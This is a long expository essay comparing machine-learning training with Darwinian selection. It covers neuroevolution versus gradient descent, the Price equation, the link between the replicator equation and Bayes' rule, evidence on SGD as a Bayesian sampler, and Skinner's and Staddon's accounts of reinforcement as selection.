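*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from a process that never calculates a gradient. The process is a simple form of neuroevolution, the training of networks by random mutation, and it works on one network. Each mutation adds a random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The program keeps the mutation if the loss doesn't rise. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, the program keeps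 the mutation with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), which is smaller for larger β, and otherwise restores the old parameters.

Whitelam and colleagues proved that, for very small mutations, each parameter moves by an average of −(βσ²/2) × slope per mutation, with Gaussian noise around that average. This is noisy gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

The one-parameter network shows why this happens. Let *w* and β both be 1, and for simplicity, let each mutation add or subtract 0.01 with equal probability instead of following a bell curve. Adding 0.01 lowers the loss, so the program always keeps the change. Subtracting 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05, and the program keeps the change about 95 per cent of the time. The small surplus of upward moves increases *w* by an average of 0.000245 per mutation, close to the formula's 0.00025. Each move is about forty times as large as this average,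 so *w* fluctuates considerably in a single run.

If β is infinite, the program rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The average movement still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues compare this to clipped gradient descent, which limits the length of a step.

The proof assumes that mutations are small and have no preferred direction, and that the loss depends only on the parameters, not on which random batch is used. For finite β, the change in loss multiplied by β must also be small. The match with noise-free gradient descent holds for the average of many runs from the same starting point. The proof makes no assumption about the network's architecture and doesn't require a population.

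In the first simulation, a network with 90 parameters learned a sine wave under the strictest test. The average of 1,000 neuroevolution runs closely followed gradient descent, apart from some discrepancy in the largest parameters. In another, a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters learned a similar curve, and the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. When β was 1,000, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still followed it.

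The match between selection and gradient descent weakens as mutations grow. According to Whitelam and colleagues, vanishingly small mutations give exact noisy gradient descent, and small ones approximate it. Larger mutations can still produce learning, but along a different path, and very large ones produce no learning in a practical amount of time. In the one-parameter example, mutations of plus or minus 1 would move *w* by an average of about 0.5, while the formula predicts 2.5.

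Whitelam and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce the same networks, which will therefore handle new data equally well. This is reasonable for the average of many runs with small mutations, but less convincing for a single run, which is what an engineer would normally use. They tested the claim only on small networks that learned simple curves.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, proved a related result for algorithms that try many random steps and take the best. As the number of trials grows without limit and the permitted step shrinks towards zero, the best step converges on the SGD step. This happens because the loss surface is almost a tilted plane over a very short distance, so the lowest point within reach lies straight down the slope.

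They acknowledge that an infinite number of trials is unrealistic, and that large learning rates have proved critical to how well SGD-trained networks perform on new data. They also give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies near the gradient. With three parameters, about 41 per cent of directions are within 80 degrees of it, but with 1,000 parameters only about one in 60 million is.

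### A dispute over the word "equivalent"

A contributor to an online forum for AI safety researchers offered a proof that an idealised form of natural selection implements SGD. In the basic model, a parent leaves an exact copy and a mutant, and one of them becomes the next parent. A fixed function scores each genome, and a higher score can only improve its chance of being selected. Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.

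Each mutation that leans to one side of the gradient has an equally likely mirror image on the other side with the same chance of winning, so the sideways movements cancel on average. Uphill mutations win more often than downhill ones, so the average step points straight up the gradient. The contributor sketched a similar argument for a larger population whose genes mix freely, but acknowledged that real natural selection doesn't fully satisfy the assumptions.

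A critic on the forum objected that this was not an equivalence. The noise in SGD comes from the examples in each batch, and it has a structure that random mutation lacks. Suppose the loss over the whole dataset has zero slope in two parameters, but every example pushes both up or both down. SGD will always move them together. In the selection model, a mutation that raises one and lowers the other is as likely as a mutation that raises both, so the two parameters move independently. The length of the selection model's steps also depends on how sharply selection responds to a difference in score, whereas an SGD step is the learning rate times the estimated slope.

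The critic also thought the agreement in direction showed little, because the average step must follow the gradient if mutations favour no direction and are too small for curvature to matter. If agreement in direction were enough, nearly every optimiser that uses scores or slopes would be equivalent to gradient descent.

The proof's author replied that contests in randomly varying environments would add sampling noise like SGD's, but conceded that the proof did not show the noise to be the same. The author also said that a more realistic model of mutation could include correlations. Practical optimisers such as Adam also change the length of their steps.

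Whitelam and colleagues' result answers part of the objection. With finite β and small mutations, the average step is proportional to the slope, so a process of mutation and testing can have a constant learning rate. But its noise is independent for each parameter, so the result doesn't answer the point about correlated noise. The critic seems right that "equivalent" is too strong for a process that shares SGD's average direction but not its noise.

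### An identity true of any change

We can't show that training is Darwinian by fitting the Price equation to it, because the equation fits every change in an average. Frank himself says that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis". In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) traces the Price equation to the product rule. Under this rule, when a quantity is *b* times *x*, its change is *b* times the change in *x*, plus the new *x* times the change in *b*. The rule also applies to differences that did not arise by evolution. Demographers use it to divide the difference between two countries' death rates into a part due to the ages of their people and a part due to the death rate at each age.

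The result also depends on what we count as the population. If the population is the single network in a training run, that network makes up all of it before and after the step, so its relative fitness is 1 and the selection term is zero. When *w* moves from 1 to 1.5, the whole change is in the transmission term, which Gardner defines as the part of the change that selection did not produce.

If the population is instead the three answers A, B and C, the change is all selection. Suppose a step raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.4, and the trait is "being B". The answers themselves don't change, so the transmission term is zero and the selection term is 0.1. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats probabilities as population shares for models trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each answer against others for the same prompt. But the arithmetic is the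 same for a pretraining step, where B comes from the training text and the model samples no answers.

Critics have called the equation empty for this reason. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballers' joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. In his view, the equation is valuable because it defines selection, even though it makes no predictions. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* also defends the equation, but accepts that the covariance in one generation isn't enough to predict the covariance in the next.

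By 1973, Price was disappointed that his equation did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population, according to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*. For example, a covariance of 0.02 could come from strong selection on little variation or weak selection on a lot. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* points out that it could also come partly from luck.

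Frank explains that to get from the equation to a claim about causes, we need to ask what would happen if something were different. Without variation, for example, selection would stop. But a training run changes its single network anyway, so selection among networks can't be the cause of that change.

The phases of training differ on the same question about answers. Suppose a model has an adjustable score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities, as language models do for tokens. If answer B has probability *p* and earns a reward of 1 while the other answers earn 0, the expected reward rises with B's score at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of the trait "being B". If the training text supplies B, the loss falls as B's score rises, at a rate of 1 − *p*.

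At *p* = 0.3, the slope is 0.21 for reinforcement learning and 0.7 for pretraining. At *p* = 0.001, the slopes are about 0.001 and 0.999. When B is very rare, reinforcement learning almost stops, as selection does when there is little variation, while the slope for pretraining increases. This simple case leaves out the many parameters that different answers share in a real network, but it gives a better reason to compare reinforcement learning with selection than the Price equation does alone.

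### What a shared average can predict

Neuroevolution and gradient descent can have the same average motion but work differently. Backpropagation calculates the slope, while neuroevolution finds it only through the mutations that survive. The two methods also need different amounts of computation. In their first simulation, Whitelam and colleagues used ten mutations to cover the same training time as one gradient step, and they averaged over 1,000 runs.

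The processes also behave differently when the steps are large. The strict form of neuroevolution would reject an overshoot like the one in the first section, where too high a learning rate raised the error. A large mutation can also land in a better region that could not be predicted from the slope at the starting point.

A defender of the comparison can reply that none of this matters if we only want to predict where the parameters will go, and physics offers a good precedent. Whitelam and colleagues based their proof on an older result about particles. That result helps explain why simulations that propose random moves and accept or reject them can approximate real motion. The simulations can give useful predictions even though real particles don't propose moves.

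The reply is sound for predictions that depend only on small average steps along a slope, such as the prediction that training can settle where every small change increases the loss. It is weaker for predictions about how a network will handle new data, because Kucharavy and colleagues cite evidence that the noise and large steps of real SGD affect this.

It also fails for predictions that depend on parts of evolution that the proofs leave out. Populations split into species, an organism's fitness can depend on what others around it do, and genes within one organism can work against each other. The critic on the forum expected a population of networks to split into separate groups, but the proof's model for larger populations excludes this by assuming that genes eventually mix throughout the population.

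The predictions that still hold follow from the slope, so we could reach them without knowing any biology. In a later review of the work, the proof's author was similarly modest about analogies with natural selection. The author expected specific evidence about neural networks to override them quite easily, but thought evolution was a good starting point where there was no such evidence.

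## Selection as Bayesian updating and gradient descent as sampling from a posterior

Selection changes the shares of types in a population by the same formula that Bayes' rule gives for revising degrees of belief. Some researchers also argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeated from many starting points, produces each network about as often as Bayes' rule predicts. If both claims hold, selection and gradient descent carry out the same kind of inference, and it may matter little which one we use to describe training. Most of the evidence about SGD comes from networks trained on labelled examples, where the data supply the right answers, as in pretraining.

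### The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

The replicator equation describes a population in which some types leave more copies than others:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose the answers A, B and C are types with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each B leaves twice as many copies as each A or C. With fitnesses of 1, 2 and 1, the average fitness is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.3. Multiplying each share by its fitness and dividing by 1.3 gives new shares of about 0.385, 0.462 and 0.154.

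Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

Suppose a student thinks A, B and C are right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The student then gets a hint that had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if B is right and a 40 per cent chance otherwise. The average likelihood is 0.2 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.52, and the posteriors are again 0.385, 0.462 and 0.154. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, and it is 1:2:1 in both cases. After ten such hints, or ten such generations, B would have 99.8 per cent.

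Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed the match between selection and Bayesian updating. This match is also why Frank's general law can include Bayesian updating.

### What the identity leaves out

The formulas are the same, but as Harper points out, a type's fitness may depend on the whole population, which makes Bayes' rule a special case of the replicator equation. If birds learn to look for the most common colour, for example, brown beetles lose their advantage as they spread. By contrast, the likelihood, which is the chance of getting the hint if B is right, doesn't depend on how many people already believe in B.

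Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as natural selection "without variation, in a fluctuating environment". The lack of new variation is a serious restriction. If a fourth answer, D, starts with a share of zero, it stays there however high its fitness, because the formula only multiplies existing shares. Shalizi also proved that, under certain conditions, updating concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth even when all of them are wrong. So if D is the right answer, the student will become increasingly confident in the least bad of A, B and C.

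Mutation can introduce D. If a tenth of the Bs' offspring are Ds, D has a share of about 0.046 in the next generation. Akyildiz (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, extended the comparison to cover this case, but it then involves more than Bayes' rule. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes alternating steps of mutation and updating, which match a method for tracking something that changes. For example, a navigator following a ship first allows for its likely movement, then updates on the next sighting. On that reading, D gains probability because the right answer may have changed to D since the last update. But a mutation in a beetle is no evidence that anything in its surroundings has changed.

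Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, adds that the identity assumes an infinite population, so it leaves out the luck that affects small ones, and that many systems follow the replicator equation without inferring anything. For example, three bank accounts holding £50, £30 and £20 follow it if the second doubles while the others earn no interest. Iacovacci thinks evolution is better understood as a series of experiments, in which a mutant offspring shows the effect of a mutation and its unmutated parent serves as the control. Ordinary training has no such control, since each step overwrites the previous network.

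The problem of missing hypotheses matters less if the hypotheses are all the possible settings of a network's parameters, because a Gaussian prior gives some probability to every region of settings. Possible settings made a poor Darwinian population because they don't exist as particular things, but hypotheses don't need to. This makes the Bayesian view of training easier to defend than the claim that training is evolution.

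### Turning gradient descent into a sampler

To apply Bayes' rule to networks, we need a prior and a likelihood for each parameter setting. Researchers often use the random distribution of starting parameters as the prior. The loss supplies the likelihood, because a language model's total loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that text. If one network gives the correct token a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.6, their losses are 1.20 and 0.51, and that token favours the second network by a factor of two. The posterior for each setting is proportional to:

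prior × e^(−total loss)

Ordinary gradient descent looks for a setting with low loss. Sampling from the posterior means visiting every setting, but visiting the more probable ones more often. In 2011, Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed a way to do this with a small change to SGD, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It takes its name from an equation for particles that drift under a force while other particles jostle them. *BayesDLL* (2023), which describes a software library for Bayesian training, gives the update, which in words is:

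new value = old value + (η/2) × slope of the log posterior + √η × random noise

The step size η is small, the gradient is estimated from a batch and scaled up to the size of the full dataset, and the noise is normally distributed with variance 1.

The one-parameter network from the first section shows the effect. It fits both of its examples perfectly at *w* = 2. If we start with no preference between values of *w* and assume that the right answers contain random errors with a variance of 1, the posterior is a bell curve centred on 2 with a variance of 0.2. Suppose *w* starts at 1, η = 0.02 and every batch contains both examples. In one step, the slope moves *w* towards 2 by 0.05, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.14 in either direction. Over many steps, *w* drifts towards 2 and then wanders around it with a variance of about 0.205, which approaches 0.2 as η shrinks.

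Without the added noise, and with a small enough learning rate, SGD settles at exactly 2, the peak of the posterior, rather than sampling from the posterior.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that the random choice of batches can sometimes supply the noise instead. With a constant learning rate, SGD first moves towards the best setting and then bounces around it. They worked out the long-run distribution of the settings it visits, and how to choose the learning rate and other controls so that this distribution approximates the posterior.

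For this to happen in the one-parameter network, the examples must disagree. Suppose both examples have input 1, but the right answer is 1 for one and 3 for the other, and each batch contains just one of them. The posterior is centred on 2 with a variance of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD's long-run variance is only about 0.01. With a learning rate of 1/3, it is exactly 0.5, so SGD has the same mean and variance as the posterior.

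The two distributions still have very different shapes. Once *w* is between 1 and 3, a batch with right answer 1 always moves it to 1.67 or below, and a batch with right answer 3 always moves it to 2.33 or above. SGD therefore never lands near 2, the most probable value. Matching the mean and variance isn't enough because the noise in this example isn't Gaussian. Smaller steps and larger batches would make the noise closer to Gaussian, but they would also reduce the variance.

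Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, stated another condition for SGD to act as a Langevin sampler. Its noise would have to be the same at every parameter setting and isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. The original pair of examples breaks the first requirement. At *w* = 1 their slopes are −2 and −8, so the slope depends on which example is chosen, but at *w* = 2 both slopes are zero and there is no noise. The critic of the "equivalence" proof in the previous section described a case that breaks the second requirement, in which every example pushes two parameters up or down together.

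These results show that an engineer can make SGD sample approximately from a posterior by adding noise or choosing settings for that purpose. Developers normally choose settings that lower the loss quickly, and they often reduce the learning rate during a run, which reduces the bouncing. So we can't assume that an ordinary run samples from the posterior over parameters.

### How often SGD finds each function

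Many parameter settings produce the same outputs, so even if SGD favours the wrong settings, it may still find each function, or pattern of outputs, about as often as the posterior predicts. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this weaker claim directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They identified each function by how the network labelled 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, different functions. They ran the training from a million random starting points, stopped each run once the network classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

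For the Bayesian side of the comparison, they wanted the distribution that would result from drawing parameters at random and keeping only the networks that made no training errors. This is a very simple form of selection, with a fitness of 1 for networks that fit the data and 0 for the rest. Random drawing would have taken far too long, so they drew a million functions from an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

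The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that both found accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian draws. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each distribution, and their probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the test images was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian draws.

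The agreement is strong, given how many functions were possible. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers and with clothing images, film reviews and radar data. They concluded that networks generalise (do well on new data) mainly because most parameter settings that fit the data produce simple functions, and only secondarily because of SGD.

They also addressed the objection that stopping early might keep SGD away from its long-run distribution. They ran one SGD variant, Adagrad, for 64 passes through the data after it had stopped making training errors, and the functions it found still closely matched the Bayesian ones. But this doesn't answer the objection for language models, because a text rarely determines its next token, so pretraining has no comparable point at which the model makes no errors. Repeating the comparison would also take thousands of pretraining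 runs.

The infinite-width approximation is a more serious weakness because real networks have finite width. If it misrepresents the functions that random finite networks produce, SGD may have matched the wrong distribution.

### Finding networks by guessing

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) avoided the approximation by drawing networks at random. Its "guess and check" method sets every parameter to a random number between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training examples, and starts again if the network gets any of them wrong. The experiments used an image network with more than 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. The training sets had to be this small because random guessing has about one chance in 4.3 billion of labelling 32 images from two classes correctly.

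The parameters could also have produced networks that fit the training images but misclassified all 10,000 test images. Yet the networks found by guessing did about as well on the test images as those trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis: among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of parameter space than those that don't. If so, almost any search that fits the data will probably find a good network, and gradient descent needs no special property to explain its success.

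Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only when their losses were similar, after adjusting for parameter size. They acknowledged that SGD did much better without this restriction, because guessing mostly found networks with higher losses.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the comparison between SGD and guessing also depends on the size of the starting parameters. With starting parameters drawn from the range −1 to 1, networks trained by SGD on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 scored an average of 83.6 per cent on new images, against 82.8 per cent for guessed networks. Parameters that large make a network's predictions very confident as soon as it classifies the training images correctly. Its loss and slopes then become tiny, and SGD almost stops. With a standard choice of smaller starting parameters, SGD scored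 96.3 per cent, and the change did not affect guessing.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the training images perfectly. SGD improved nearly all of them on new images, so it moves from typical networks that fit the data to a small and unusually good part of the space. Widening the networks helped SGD but made little difference to guessing. Adding layers generally hurt guessing and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it. These results suggest that width has its effect by changing how SGD searches, while the effect of depth comes from the architecture itself.

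More recent work suggests that the amount of data affects the answer. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose parameters could only be −1 or 1. They estimated how many parameter settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy by using a random walk from statistical physics instead of guessing. This let them use up to 600 training images in ten classes, although some runs took more than 900 million steps per walker.

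For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

| Training images | Test accuracy of a typical random network that fits them | Test accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

SGD's advantage shrank from 27.4 points to 6.7 as the number of images increased, although for a deeper network it grew slightly between 300 and 600 images. With 600 images, SGD was ahead by 6.7 to 11.7 points across three architectures and two datasets. Pakman and colleagues also report that Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger datasets and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as SGD's or better, though in one case this stopped being true for wide enough networks. More data therefore seems to make the space of networks more important and the search method less important, but language models are far larger than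 the networks in these experiments.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved that a random choice among networks that fit the data can generalise even when the networks are much larger than necessary. Suppose a small network of width *w* and depth *d* explains the data, and we randomly choose a network of width *W* and depth *D* from those that fit *n* training examples. With high probability, the share of new cases that the chosen network gets wrong is at most roughly proportional to *wdWD*/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the large network's width doubles this bound but roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The bound grows slowly because the small network's function can be built into the large network in a great many ways, which together fill much of the space of networks that fit.

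The theorem shows that good generalisation doesn't require gradient descent, but not that gradient descent works by random choice. The two explanations can both be true. The architecture may make good networks common among those that fit the training data, while SGD finds better ones than a random draw would.

### Extending the posterior to reward

Reinforcement learning has no text or labels from which to calculate a likelihood. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, used regret instead, the gap between a network's expected reward and the highest that any setting of its parameters could achieve. Their posterior is proportional to:

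prior × e^(−*n*β × regret)

Here *n* corresponds to the number of observed attempts, and researchers choose β. If *n*β is 10 and two networks have equal priors, the one with 0.1 less regret is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Unlike a likelihood, a reward doesn't determine how much the evidence should count, so the posterior depends on the choice of β.

Elliott and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in an 11 × 11 grid, then used Langevin sampling to explore parameter settings near those of the trained network. They found that the network's internal structure kept getting simpler after its behaviour had almost stopped changing. They used the posterior to study trained networks, but didn't test whether reward training finds networks as often as the posterior predicts. Mingard and colleagues ran that test for networks trained on labelled images.

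### Does the choice between evolution and gradient descent still matter?

One case where it doesn't is Whitelam and colleagues' mutation process from the previous section. Physicists have long used its rule for keeping or rejecting changes because, in the long run, the process visits each setting of the weights in proportion to e^(−β × loss), where a larger β makes the rule stricter. If β is 1, the loss is the total loss, and the prior is uniform, this is the same posterior that Langevin dynamics samples from. One process tests random mutations and the other follows a noisy gradient, but after a long enough run, nobody could tell from a network which process had produced it.

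A prediction about networks drawn in this way depends only on the posterior, so it is the same whether the process is called evolution or gradient descent. The posterior gives more probability to networks that fit the data and to functions that many parameter settings produce.

Real training differs from this ideal in ways that make the choice matter. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods together, so the order of the evidence doesn't change the posterior, but it does change the result of SGD. In the example with conflicting answers, suppose *w* starts at 2 and the learning rate is 1/3. If SGD trains on the answer 1 and then 3, *w* ends at about 2.44, but if it trains on 3 and then 1, *w* ends at about 1.56. The posterior is centred on 2 either way. Language models go through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a chosen order, and a posterior based on all the data at once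 wouldn't reflect that order.

A single run also produces only one network. Even if SGD sampled perfectly, that network would be like one beetle picked from a population. Mingard and colleagues saw a distribution only because they trained a million networks, none of which competed with or affected any other. The agreement they found is therefore evidence about what happens across separate runs and doesn't show that any one run contains a population.

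SGD also needs far less computation than guess and check, which becomes impractical with a few dozen images, while SGD can train on trillions of tokens. The two methods don't always find equally good networks either, as Peleg and Hein's results show. The posterior describes which networks fit the data and how much of the space they fill, but not the path a search takes through that space. To explain why SGD beats a random draw, we still need to know how it uses the gradient.

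## Skinner's view that reinforcement is itself a kind of selection

Bank accounts can obey the replicator equation without undergoing selection, so a shared formula doesn't make two processes the same. In *Selection by consequences* (1981, reprinted with commentaries in 1984), Skinner made the stronger claim that natural selection and operant conditioning work by the same kind of cause. If he was right, Skinnerian learning is a form of selection, so "Darwinian" and "Skinnerian" aren't rival descriptions of a learning process.

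### One kind of cause at three levels

Skinner explained a rat's lever press by the food that followed earlier presses, although the rat seems to press for the sake of the food to come. Similarly, beetles are brown because of what happened to their ancestors, not in order to hide. He called this kind of cause "selection by consequences" and thought it worked at three levels.

Natural selection is the oldest kind of selection in Skinner's account. As *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* summarises it, selection presumably began with a molecule that could reproduce itself, and reproduction was the first consequence. Natural selection equips a species only for conditions like those its ancestors met, but operant conditioning lets an individual acquire behaviour that suits new conditions. For operant conditioning to evolve, animals had to become sensitive to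 certain consequences and have a supply of behaviour that wasn't tied to particular triggers.

Natural selection and conditioning can produce the same behavior, as when a chick pecks at grain by instinct and is also rewarded with food. Conditioning can also replace natural selection as the source of some behavior, because a species that learns quickly has less need of inborn habits.

The third level is culture. Skinner thought it became much more important once people's vocal muscles came under operant control and they could speak. He held that a practice evolves because of its effect on the group, not because it rewards individual members.

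*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (Wasserman, 2025) still defends all three levels and uses the violin as an example of the third. Researchers measured the sound holes of 470 violins and found that they had changed gradually over several centuries, from the round openings of medieval fiddles to the long f-shaped holes of the great Italian instruments. Longer holes made the instruments louder. The researchers thought the changes were small enough to have begun as carving mistakes, which makers then copied because the louder violins did better.

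That is possible, but makers who gradually lengthened the holes on purpose would have left a similar record. The example also doesn't support Skinner's claim about groups, because buyers who preferred louder violins rewarded the individual makers.

Wasserman takes his motto from the psychologist John Donahoe, who wrote that natural selection produces the appearance of design and reinforcement the appearance of intention. Donahoe also specified that reinforcement selects a relation between surroundings and behaviour, such as pressing when a light is on, rather than a response alone. He held that this relation is stored in the strengths of connections between nerve cells. He applied the same principle to classical conditioning. Pavlov's dogs, which Godfrey-Smith uses as an example of learning *without* selection, would then be an example of selection too, but only if we count connections between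 nerve cells as the competing variants.

### Pigeons that got food whatever they did

Skinner's best-known evidence for the power of reinforcement came from a 1948 experiment. He gave hungry pigeons food every 15 seconds regardless of what they did, and nearly every bird developed an odd, repetitive habit. He called this superstition and explained the habits as accidents. A bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food arrived.

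Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons received food on a timer, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals averaging 8 seconds. Two of these birds later had to peck a key for food, as did two others that had never received free food on a timer.

Soon after eating, a bird might turn in circles, flap its wings or sidle along the wall. As the next feeding approached, it settled into one activity and usually continued it until the food came. In all four birds, that activity eventually became pecking at the wall around the food opening. The pattern was much the same when the birds had to peck for their food.

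How pecking developed is hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, and they were most often doing this when food arrived. By Skinner's reasoning the habit should have grown stronger, but it disappeared abruptly. One bird did not peck in any of its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth.

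Pigeons peck at food, and Staddon and Simmelhag thought that regular feeding had made the birds peck before the food arrived, much as Pavlov's bell brought out salivation. They pointed to an experiment by Williams and Williams, in which pigeons kept pecking a lit key even though each peck cancelled the food that was about to come. They didn't think this explained everything, since one bird kept its head in the opening until they changed the feeding schedule. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, a later review of work with animals and people, also found little support for Skinner's idea of accidental reinforcement.

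Staddon and Simmelhag generalized from this by applying Darwin's division between variation and selection to learning. Darwin admitted he didn't know the laws of variation, but he could study selection without them. In their account, principles of variation cover everything that produces behaviour before reward can act on it, such as past experience in similar situations, inborn responses and a tendency to repeat or alternate actions. Principles of reinforcement cover the removal of behaviours that are less closely tied to reward than others.

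On this account, food that comes regardless of behaviour can't select anything. Staddon and Simmelhag compared Skinner's explanation to breeding white mice for 20 generations without choosing them by colour, then attributing their whiteness to "accidental selection". The mice are white because the first ones were, and the pigeons likewise peck because pecking is natural to their species.

Staddon and Simmelhag also thought that reinforcement only eliminates behaviour and never strengthens it. This is hard to test. Suppose an animal does A, B and C, and only B earns food. Doubling the tendency to do B gives the same new frequencies as halving the tendencies to do A and C. Staddon and Simmelhag conceded that their claim was closer to a definition than a finding, because we observe only that one behaviour comes to predominate.

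Staddon and Simmelhag have better evidence from what happens when reward stops. An animal's behaviour then becomes more varied, as a body part often does when natural selection no longer maintains it. Old habits can also return, just as ancestral traits sometimes reappear in domestic breeds. Staddon and Simmelhag had often seen old habits return in pigeons trained on different tasks, but they found only one published report of it, about porpoises. They called the likeness to evolution a compelling analogy but not yet a theory.

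Their results weaken Skinner's explanation of superstition but support his larger thesis. If reinforcement is a kind of selection, it should depend on the behavior the animal produces, just as natural selection depends on the variation in a population.

### A population of behaviours that breeds

In *A General Account of Selection* (2001), the philosopher David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behaviour analyst Sigrid Glenn tried to say exactly what natural selection and conditioning share. They named three ingredients: replication, variation and interaction with the environment. These must alternate, so that the interaction makes some variants replicate more than others. They applied the account to genes, the immune system and operant learning, and described all three processes as extremely wasteful because most variants fail.

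The psychologist Jack McDowell went further and built a learner in which behaviours breed. According to Emory University, where he worked, the program's virtual animal has a population of 100 potential behaviours. Each is a string of ten 0s and 1s that represents a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Numbers within a certain range count as successful, like different ways of pressing the same lever. In an experiment with two levers, the ranges might be 471 to 511 and 512 to 552.

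At each moment the program picks one behaviour at random, and the animal performs it. The program then breeds a new generation. If the behaviour earned a reward, the program is more likely to choose parents whose numbers are close to that behaviour's number. Otherwise, it chooses parents at random. Each digit of a child comes from one parent or the other with equal probability. The program then mutates a few children by flipping one digit in each.

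Suppose the parents are 480 and 500, which are 0111100000 and 0111110100 in binary. They differ in only two digits, so their child must be 480, 484, 496 or 500, all of which work the first lever. If the child is 480, five of the ten possible mutations leave it within the range. Flipping the first digit turns it into 992, which works neither lever.

McDowell tested the model against equations that describe how animals respond to different rates of reward. The simplest covers a single lever:

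response rate = *k* × reward rate ÷ (reward rate + *r*)

Here *k* is the highest response rate the animal approaches, and *r* is the reward rate at which it responds half as fast as that. If *k* is 100 presses a minute and *r* is 20 rewards an hour, the equation gives 50 presses a minute for 20 rewards an hour, 75 for 60, and 90 for 180. This curve is called Herrnstein's hyperbola, after the psychologist Richard Herrnstein. With two levers, his matching law states that animals divide their responses in the same proportion as the rewards. A later version allows for a bias towards one lever and for imperfect sensitivity:

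ratio of responses = bias × (ratio of rewards)^sensitivity

With no bias and a sensitivity of 0.8, an animal that gets three times as much food from the left lever as from the right presses the left about 2.4 times as often.

The model does well on these tests. According to *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, the responses in McDowell's first study, in 2004, closely followed the hyperbola and in some conditions resembled those of rats. McDowell and Caron (2007) found that a modern version of the hyperbola described the virtual animals' settled response rates well. The laboratory at Emory University reports that the virtual animals in all its studies so far have conformed to every equation of matching theory that holds for live animals.

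This is impressive because nobody wrote the equations into the program. Selection, reproduction and mutation were enough to produce matching. But the equations describe average response rates after behaviour has settled, and a quite different mechanism could produce the same averages. The program also defines fitness as closeness to the behaviour just rewarded, which helps it by building in information about which behaviours resemble one another that a real animal has to get from somewhere.

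### Dennett's argument that learning must involve selection

McDowell's model shows that learning *could* work by selection. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) argued that learning must work by selection in some form, a thesis on which he later based his tower. His essay "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" takes its title from the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat actions that turn out well.

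Dennett argued that psychologists have to explain where intelligence comes from, whereas economists can assume that people are fairly intelligent. If psychologists explain a clever animal by a clever part inside it, they still have to explain the clever part. Darwin had shown how to avoid this kind of circle by explaining good design through a process that has no intelligence in it. The law of effect does the same for learning. An animal starts with many more or less arbitrary links between situations and responses, and reward mechanically makes some of them recur.

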